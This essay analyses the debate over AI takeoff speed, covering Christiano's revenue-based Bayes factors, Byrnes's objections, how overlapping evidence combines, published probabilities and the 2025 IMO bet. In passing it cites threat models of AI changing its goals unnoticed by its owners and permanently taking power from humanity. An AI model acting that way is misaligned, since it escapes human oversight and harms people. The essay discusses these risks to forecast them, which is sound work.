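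Whether the fixes can keep up depends partly on how much AI speeds up alignment research. The critic notes that companies can train models to do useful safety work with checkable results, such as reading records of other models' behaviour and spotting cheating. Several commenters answered that AI is still much better at programming than at alignment's conceptual questions, so it will speed up capability research more than alignment research. Another disagreed, citing experiments in which AI agents had produced stronger published results in safety research than in capability research. He suggested that safety experiments often need less compute, which lets an AI researcher try more ideas. The reply was that these experiments were not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence, for which nobody yet has a reliable test of success.

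## How large an update does the evidence justify?

A faster takeoff gives developers less time to notice and fix such problems. Skeptics think deep learning's record should greatly lower people's credence in a fast takeoff, but few put a number on the change. Christiano did so in a 2023 online discussion, where he used AI revenue to estimate a Bayes factor. He also complained that fast-takeoff proponents, particularly Yudkowsky, weren't acknowledging evidence against their view.

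### Christiano's revenue calculation

Most people in the debate expect explosive economic growth eventually, so Christiano asked how much AI will earn before that growth begins. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will first bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast-takeoff view they will bring in less, but proponents rarely say how much less. Christiano supposed that the figure could be anywhere from $10 million a year (the scale of ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion a year.

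That range covers six tenfold steps. If the fast-takeoff view spreads its prediction evenly on a logarithmic scale, takeoff has a one-in-six chance of coming during each step. Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion, two steps up from the bottom. On the fast-takeoff view, the chance of getting that far without a takeoff was two thirds. The slow-takeoff view doesn't specify when revenue will pass $1 billion, only that it will do so before takeoff, so its chance is close to 1. Dividing 1 by two thirds gives a Bayes factor of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, four of the six steps have gone, the fast-takeoff chance is one third, and the factor is 3. For yearly revenue of *R* dollars, the rule is

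$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{6}{13-\log_{10}R}$$

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years of 2023, if not sooner. It has far exceeded that. Anthropic told US regulators that its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion a month later. The two companies' combined total is about $131 billion a year, which makes the factor 3.2.

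The exact revenue hardly matters, because the scale is logarithmic. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that earlier figures for OpenAI were higher because they counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Adding that $20 billion back raises the factor to 3.3. Doubling the total, to allow for Google and every other AI company, raises it to 3.8. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so actual sales in the past twelve months were lower, but halving the total still leaves a factor of 2.7.

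Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue, which depends on details such as whether a transaction happens inside one company or between two. Spending gives a similar answer. Anthropic alone has committed to $451.6 billion of purchases and leases by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing. This commitment averages over $100 billion a year.

The table shows what these factors do to the probability of a fast takeoff.

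| Probability beforehand | After $1 billion (factor 1.5) | After $100 billion (factor 3) | After $100 billion, if the range ends at $100 trillion (factor 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 86% | 75% | 79% |

The last column uses Christiano's concession that AI might have to earn about $100 trillion a year, close to today's entire world output, before revenue alone could settle the matter. The range then has seven tenfold steps, three of which remain after $100 billion, so the factor is 7/3.

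The size of the update also depends on where the range starts. Steven Byrnes, who was arguing with Christiano in the same discussion, pointed out that translation is reportedly a $60-billion-a-year industry and that tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He thought nobody reasonable would have predicted that ordinary AI would stay below $1 billion permanently. If he was right, passing the first two steps is not evidence for the slow-takeoff view. The range from $1 billion to $10 trillion has only four tenfold steps, and reaching $100 billion takes two of them, so the update is a factor of 2.

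How much a factor of 2 or 3 matters depends on a person's starting odds. Someone who began at even odds would now think fast takeoff fairly unlikely, but someone who began at 90% would still expect it. Another participant asked why Christiano criticised fast-takeoff proponents for not being hugely moved by evidence of about this strength, since they could update fully and still favour the same hypothesis. Christiano answered that a factor of 2 is about as much evidence as people normally get between realistic views on messy questions. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring one every few years.

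Christiano acknowledged that the calculation is odd because, until takeoff comes, rising revenue can only count against a fast one. He compared it to Alice thinking the world will end at a fixed time and Bob thinking it will end at a random moment before then. Bob's view becomes less likely every day the world survives. The reasoning is sound, but it supports the view that takeoff will never happen just as much as it supports Christiano's.

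On Christiano's own assumptions, a fast takeoff becomes less likely overall as revenue grows without one, but more likely during the next tenfold rise. Starting from even odds, the chance of a fast takeoff during any particular tenfold step was about 8%. Once revenue has passed $100 billion, the total probability is down to 25%, but it is split between only two remaining steps. The chance of a fast takeoff before revenue reaches $1 trillion is therefore 12.5%.

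### Does a belief in fast takeoff predict revenue?

Byrnes's more basic objection was that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he never made. Byrnes doesn't regard language models as an early form of general AI, and he thinks none exists yet. In his view, Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. Believing in fast takeoff doesn't imply an answer to that question, and Byrnes denied that having no answer means predicting that all answers are equally likely.

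Byrnes compared his belief in fast takeoff to the law of conservation of energy. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a half-life of about 12 years. The law helps a physicist work out the total energy of what the decay produces, but it doesn't give the half-life. It would be silly to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life anywhere from a millionth of a billionth of a second to the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less when it turns out to be 12 years. A physicist would predict the half-life from other knowledge of nuclei. Byrnes would likewise predict revenue from what language models can do and how big their markets are, and he didn't think the actual revenue should affect his belief in fast takeoff.

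Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't be that neutral. If the systems Byrnes dismisses transform the world before general AI arrives, takeoff was slow, whatever comes afterwards. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier systems will have limited effects, perhaps less than $10 trillion a year. Some level of revenue must count against that view, even if the whole update comes as revenue grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The most realistic exception Christiano saw was for someone who expects general AI so soon that ordinary AI has no time to grow.

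As another exception, Byrnes proposed that language models might become as important as cars or the internet and then level off. Christiano asked where they would level off, and what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. Byrnes later said he had thought about the question at length, but he kept most of the details private. He agreed that everyone who hadn't expected language models to become so capable, including himself, had to update on that, but he wasn't sure the models' revenue justified any further update.

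Christiano has the stronger case on the main point, and Byrnes's later writing supports him. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in a world not wildly different from today's, probably before anyone has deployed the new kind of AI. He expects nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling of the economy beforehand. Such a system would need so little computing power that its developers would feel little pressure to earn money from it, and they would gain more by improving it than by selling it. His prediction also assumes that language models will not transform the world first.

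But Byrnes is right that Christiano's even spread doesn't match his own prediction. If he thinks language models will level off somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then he expected revenue to reach $131 billion, and the Bayes factor so far is 1. If his prediction is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, revenue of about $3.2 trillion would give a factor of 2 against him.

His argument depends on the levelling-off because his timeline leaves plenty of time for revenue to grow. In 2025 he guessed that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That was about a quarter more than three months earlier. If the two companies' combined revenue grew at that pace, it would increase 2.4-fold a year and reach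 $10 trillion in about five years.

Revenue growth shows some signs of slowing. OpenAI's revenue was flat for the two months to the end of November, and Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A slowdown at one or two companies could be due to competition alone. If revenue across the whole industry stayed flat for years while companies kept building bigger language models, that would be evidence for Byrnes's view.

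Rapid revenue growth doesn't favour slow takeoff for people with very short timelines, because they expect capabilities to grow much faster still. Suppose AI surpasses human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers about as likely as not. If the combined revenue grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach only about $340 billion by then, less than half a percent of world output. AI would have become superhuman long before it earned the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Christiano expects to come first.

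### How likely was a smooth record before a jump?

Christiano's calculation is one way to estimate *q*, the probability of a smooth record like the present one if a jump is still to come. Every such argument needs an estimate of *q*. The probability of the same record if no jump is coming is at most 1, so the Bayes factor against a jump is at most 1/*q*.

If *q* is 0.8, the factor is at most 1.25. Someone who started with a 50% chance of a jump would end no lower than 44%, and someone who started at 90% would end no lower than 88%. If *q* is 0.2, the factor is at most 5, and the same two people could fall to 17% and 64%. These limits assume that a smooth record was certain without a jump, which is too generous to the skeptics. Reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of progress in 2024, which nobody relying on the earlier trend expected. If a record this smooth had only a 70% chance without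 a jump, the factors would drop to 0.875 and 3.5, and a factor of 0.875 counts slightly in favour of a jump.

One way to choose *q* is to ask how soon people expected the jump. Someone who thought in 2012 that it had a 10% chance of coming each year would have put the chance of 14 years without one at about 23%. Someone who thought the yearly chance was 1.5% would have said about 81%. Both could have called themselves believers in fast takeoff, but the first should now update more, because the Bayes factor against their view is about three and a half times as large.

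The size of the update also depends on what was expected to cause the jump. People who expected a jump only after AI took over AI research had little reason to expect one in 2018 or 2022, when AI could do almost none of that research. At least one of them says they were still mildly surprised by how smooth progress was, which suggests a *q* somewhat below 0.8.

Hindsight makes it hard to estimate how probable the record was under the fast-takeoff view. A proponent who has seen the record can come to believe they would always have given it a 90% chance, and a skeptic can decide that the fast-takeoff view nearly ruled it out. Predictions written down at the time would settle this, but Yudkowsky wrote only that a fast, local increase was likely "at some point". Christiano says that if people won't state what their view predicts, he will use his own understanding of it. That is a reasonable way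 to update his own beliefs, but it doesn't show that his opponents failed to update theirs.

### Why the arguments can't simply be multiplied

Skeptics have several arguments, but these share much of their evidence, so giving each one a Bayes factor and multiplying them would count that evidence more than once. If the arguments were independent, five with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 32, enough to take someone from 90% to 22%.

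Bayes factors multiply only when each one measures what an observation adds to those already counted. For two observations, *A* and *B*, the combined factor is

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{no jump})}{P(A\mid \text{jump})}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,\ \text{no jump})}{P(B\mid A,\ \text{jump})}$$

Suppose the steady rise in scores on Epoch's index had a 90% chance of occurring if no jump is ahead and a 45% chance if one is. It then favors "no jump" by a factor of 2. The steady rise in AI revenue, taken alone, might also favor it by a factor of 2. But anyone who already knows that AI models have become steadily more capable will expect companies to sell more of them, whether or not a jump is coming. If, given the index scores, the rise in revenue had a 90% chance without a jump ahead and an 80% chance with one, it adds a factor of only 1.125. The combined factor is then 2.25 instead of 4, and someone who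 began 90% confident that a jump was coming ends at 80% instead of 69%.

The evidence for the argument from many small improvements overlaps in the same way. Smooth scores, growing sales and the long list of modest advances have largely the same cause, which is that companies found a method that improves with scale and have released a slightly better language model every few weeks or months. Gundlach and colleagues' work on where the gains came from does add new evidence, because smooth scores could have hidden a few large insights. But they found that two changes account for most of the measured gain, which counts somewhat against the argument.

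Two other arguments don't belong in the product. Christiano's and Pope's accounts of human evolution only cancel a reason to expect a jump. Someone who went from 50% to 67% by counting the human leap as a factor of 2 in favour of a jump should return to 50%, not drop to 33%, if they fully accept Pope's account. The argument that alignment techniques keep working is about how dangerous a takeoff would be and has little bearing on its speed.

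Fast-takeoff proponents face the same problem when they add up evidence of acceleration. METR's estimate, reports from Anthropic's staff and several of the AI Futures Project's forecasts all draw on one company's progress over about a year.

### Which kinds of fast takeoff lose the most?

Each argument tests some kinds of fast takeoff much harder than others.

| Argument | What it mainly tests | What it leaves open |
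|---|---|---|
| Loss and general test scores have improved smoothly | A sudden general jump from scaling up language models | A jump from a different kind of AI |
| Most advances were modest and useful straight away | One insight that turns weak AI into superhuman AI | An insight that nobody has had yet |
| AI earned over $100 billion a year before takeoff | FOOM from a small project in a world with little AI | A takeoff too soon for revenue to grow much more |
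| Evolution didn't select apes for culture | The human leap as a precedent | Every other reason to expect a jump |
| AI sped up AI research modestly before speeding it up greatly | Self-improvement that begins abruptly | A takeoff within months once the feedback is strong |

A single probability for "fast takeoff" hides these differences. The next table splits an initial 50% among four kinds of fast takeoff and gives each a made-up chance of producing the record so far. The last column is the product of the first two, divided by the sum of those products.

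| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of the record so far | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small project builds a self-improving AI in a world with little AI | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Scaling up language models produces a sudden general jump | 15% | 30% | 7% |
| AI takes over AI research and progress then explodes | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| A new kind of AI replaces language models and jumps | 10% | 80% | 12% |
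| No fast takeoff | 50% | 90% | 66% |

The total probability of fast takeoff falls from 50% to 34%, a Bayes factor of about 2 against it. But the small self-improving project, which is closest to the original idea of FOOM, loses most of its probability, while the two kinds that depend on something new become slightly more likely. They gain because the record was more probable under them than on average across all five hypotheses. Skeptics and proponents can therefore both be right, since the record is strong evidence against the scenario Yudkowsky debated with Hanson in 2008 but barely changes the probability of the one proponents worry about now.

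The proponent can legitimately move from the first scenario to the third if they already gave the third some probability, as this example assumes. If they thought of it only after seeing the record, it should start with a lower probability, because people can always find a version of a theory that fits what has happened. Yudkowsky had stressed AI that improves AI since his debate with Hanson, so that part of the third scenario is old, but the idea that it would begin inside a large company already selling advanced AI to millions of people is newer.

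The example leaves out METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. An explosion driven by AI research would have to start with a speed-up like this, so the finding favors that hypothesis over the others in which progress jumps. It favors the hypothesis much less over slow takeoff, because Christiano expected AI to speed up research too.

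## What probabilities do the two camps give, and why do they differ?

Few people in either camp have published a probability of fast takeoff. Those who have were often estimating different events, so people with similar forecasts can give very different numbers.

### Estimates of takeoff speed

Christiano has given the most numbers. In the online discussions around his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he put about 30% on fast takeoff by his own test, in which world output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. He compared such a takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expects. He didn't think this was overconfident, because he gave similar probabilities to several other strange futures, including one where explosive growth never comes and one where a single dominant power halts growth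 before output doubles in four years.

Christiano may have moved towards expecting a faster takeoff since then. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter who had talked to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave slow takeoff, by the same test, a 40% chance. This is second-hand, and the size of any shift is unclear. If his 30% for fast takeoff in 2021 assumed that growth would explode, he was giving slow takeoff 70%. If the 30% was instead a share of all outcomes, including the two futures without explosive growth, he was giving slow takeoff between 30% and 50%, and 40% would be consistent with no change.

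Christiano had never ruled out a short takeoff. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and that "there's a real chance that it's months". At the time he put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at about 15%. Another researcher told him that anyone who raised that figure to 50% should also expect a faster takeoff. If Christiano now expects powerful AI sooner, that alone could explain a shift toward expecting a faster takeoff.

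Belrose sounds much firmer. In a 2023 discussion, Belrose called hard takeoff "absurdly unlikely" and FOOM "pretty ludicrous". Another participant quoted a forecast that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them. Belrose agreed, as long as "far" meant something like five times better, but did not consider this FOOM.

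In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) gave FOOM a probability of "much less than one percent". His version requires an AI to find a far faster way of improving itself that works across many tasks and keeps working through enormous gains. The AI also has to become an agent with radically different goals, and its owners have to fail to notice the change.

People who expect sudden jumps have mostly used words instead of numbers. According to *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls the sudden arrival of superintelligence his central expectation but gives no probability.

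Two other estimates come from people outside the camps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance in 2022, about four points lower than before the debate. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work and AI that is clearly superhuman.

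| Person | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2021 | World output doubles in one year without first doubling over four | about 30% |
| Christiano | 2021 | The more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky expects | 10–20% |
| Metaculus users | 2022 | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | 69% |
| Christiano, according to a commenter | 2026 | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | 40% |
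| Hanson | 2023 | FOOM, including an AI that becomes an agent and changes its goals unnoticed | much less than 1% |
| Belrose | 2023 | Hard takeoff | "absurdly unlikely" |
| Belrose | 2023 | AI goes from professional level to well beyond it in under a year | expected |
| Pope | 2023 | AI progress bends sharply upwards once AI does most AI research | possible, no figure |
| Barnett and colleagues | 2025 | AI spends a long time being powerful but unable to take over | expected, no figure |
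| Byrnes | 2025 | A new kind of AI goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years | expected, no figure |
| MIRI | 2025 | AI with human-level generality quickly leads to superintelligence | "likely" |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI becomes clearly superhuman within 1, 4 or 10 years of being able to do 90% of knowledge work | 25%, 50%, 75% |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are left out because they mainly concern when AI will reach certain levels.

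Researchers who build AI are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as its natural consequence, but they disagreed about when and how fast it would happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

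Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited to these interviews through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

The risk of human extinction is a separate question from whether AI capability will jump suddenly. Pope put that risk at about 5% in 2023, and he and Belrose later gave about 1%, not counting deliberate misuse of AI. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of human control before 2100. Belrose expects AI to surpass humans quickly but also expects alignment to work. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely than Yudkowsky does, but he sees a good chance that AI will permanently take power from humanity.

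### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Belrose and Byrnes both expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a year or two, but they disagree about the period before that. Belrose's year begins with AI that already matches professionals at almost everything, which people would have watched it learn to do, whereas Byrnes's two years begin with a system that hardly anyone has noticed. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts with several competing definitions, and wishes people would rely on them less.

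In 2021, Christiano gave a probability of 30% using the doubling test and 10–20% for Yudkowsky's scenario. Changing the definition lowered his odds by a factor of about two to four, even though his beliefs stayed the same.

Hanson's estimate is lower partly because he includes more conditions. Suppose he gave even odds to each of three conditions: the AI becomes an agent, its goals change radically, and its owners don't notice. Together they would have a one-in-eight chance. Giving the whole scenario 1% would then mean giving the burst of self-improvement alone 8%, close to the bottom of Christiano's range. Hanson said "much less" than 1%, so a gap would probably remain. One reader of his essay noted that some of his conditions tend to occur together. An AI that is very good at improving itself would probably improve both quickly and broadly, so treating speed and breadth as separate unlikely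 events makes the scenario look too improbable.

### How much comes from priors?

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed which earlier technologies AI will resemble. Christiano expected it to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else. He argued that innovations start small, and that by the time they matter to the world they have become industries, where progress is more predictable. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme exception, though the Manhattan Project still took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the United States was already spending enormous sums on weapons.

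Yudkowsky answered that he expected general AI to be different from earlier technologies, which was why he worried about it far more than about coal or nuclear weapons. More examples of technologies that developed gradually would therefore do little to change his mind. Christiano granted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI got better at improving AI the way AlphaZero got better at games, but said that this would surprise him.

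Another prior concerns whether language models will lead to general AI at all. Byrnes is confident that they won't, whereas one participant in these debates gave about a 65% chance that they would be the main route if general AI arrives before 2035. Suppose two people agree that a fast takeoff has a 15% chance if language models lead to general AI and a 60% chance if a new kind of AI does. If they disagree only about which route is likelier, the one who gives language models 65% should put fast takeoff at about 31%, and the one who gives them 5% should put it at about 58%.

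### How much comes from reading the same evidence differently?

AlphaGo is the clearest case of two people drawing opposite lessons from the same result. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating system based on wins and losses. By DeepMind's figures, its best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in roughly five years. Some of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in rating. After allowing for both, Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend, a bigger lead than he had first thought.

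He still did not find this very surprising, because so few people had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He thought AlphaGo showed what happens in a neglected field, and that AI as a whole is no longer neglected. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo as a jump, and worried that people can always search the past for a measure that makes a jump look smooth.

The early GPT models caused a similar argument. Barnett pointed out that they had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that trends continue only when somebody finds the next method that works, and that a Penn Treebank score doesn't show when a model will become useful. Yudkowsky said that the abilities people care about jump, and that pointing to smooth curves was a "shell game". Christiano offered to predict those abilities by any measure Yudkowsky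 chose, including jobs done by AI and money paid for it.

A rough calculation suggests that the two camps differ mainly because of their priors. Suppose, for illustration, that a proponent gives 90% to the extreme takeoff that Christiano put at 10–20%. Both are judging the same event, so definitions can't explain the gap. The proponent's odds are 36 to 81 times Christiano's, but the Bayes factors Christiano drew from AI revenue were around 2 or 3. If he had counted a factor of 3 against fast takeoff and the proponent had not updated at all, their prior odds would still have differed by a factor of 12 to 27. Any proponent who is nearly certain of an extreme takeoff must have started with very different expectations from Christiano's.

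### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years. The question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work under its time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. They bet credibility instead of money.

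Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). The estimates were also rough. Christiano first gave less than 4% and doubled his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, so his revision was as large as the gap between the two men.

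Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model took two exams of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the bet later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

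Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a Bayes factor of about 2.3. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors would limit AI more than the slow pace of scaling would. But he also listed reasons why the bet would be weak evidence about takeoff. Nobody had a trend in Olympiad results to extrapolate, few companies had invested in automated proofs, and the work had little economic value. The result therefore couldn't test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded, profitable fields.

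The bet didn't separate the two camps well either. One commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky, thought most deep-learning researchers would have given an even higher probability than his. Christiano said this made him uneasy and he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Winning gold also depends on which problems come up. A juror for a similar competition noted that in 2015 a specialised program could have scored 35 of the 42 points without being able to solve the hardest problem.

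AI's gold medal at the 2025 IMO wasn't much of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes most of that year's problems as easy to medium for the contest. AI could already solve problems like these, so the medal mainly showed that it had become more reliable. The AI systems failed to solve the one exceptionally hard problem. Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. He lost because AI improved sooner than he expected, which is only weak evidence that it will improve suddenly.

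### Why the two found so little to bet on

Christiano had offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. The two men spent hours looking for disagreements, but their views differ most about what happens near the end. When they have to predict the next few years, both extend the current trend.

The two camps also care about different things. Christiano wanted to predict revenue and investment, while Yudkowsky was more interested in impressive demonstrations that might earn nothing. When they discussed machine translation, Christiano guessed that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky's view allowed for a sudden leap in how many people used it, but that might not show up in revenue if competition kept prices low.

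Yudkowsky's view also allows for surprises, but he doesn't predict which trends will break, so he can only give many unlikely events somewhat higher probabilities than Christiano does. Testing this difference takes many questions. Christiano imagined five surprising developments that he would put at 5% each and Yudkowsky at 20%. If the five were independent and none happened, the Bayes factor in Christiano's favour would be about 2.4. They never put together such a list, and a single Olympiad question cannot substitute for one.

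Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano also thought the programmer salaries were unlikely, and he expected the $10 trillion training run only after people had faced the main danger from AI.

The remaining candidate for a bet was a four-year doubling of the world economy, which bears directly on takeoff speed. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could win only once explosive growth had begun, which he expected to happen shortly before everyone died. Christiano suggested paying him early if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but admitted that this was unsatisfying because Yudkowsky would still get the money right before the end. In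 a later discussion, another participant was willing to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first, but warned that the same problem would make the terms hard to write.
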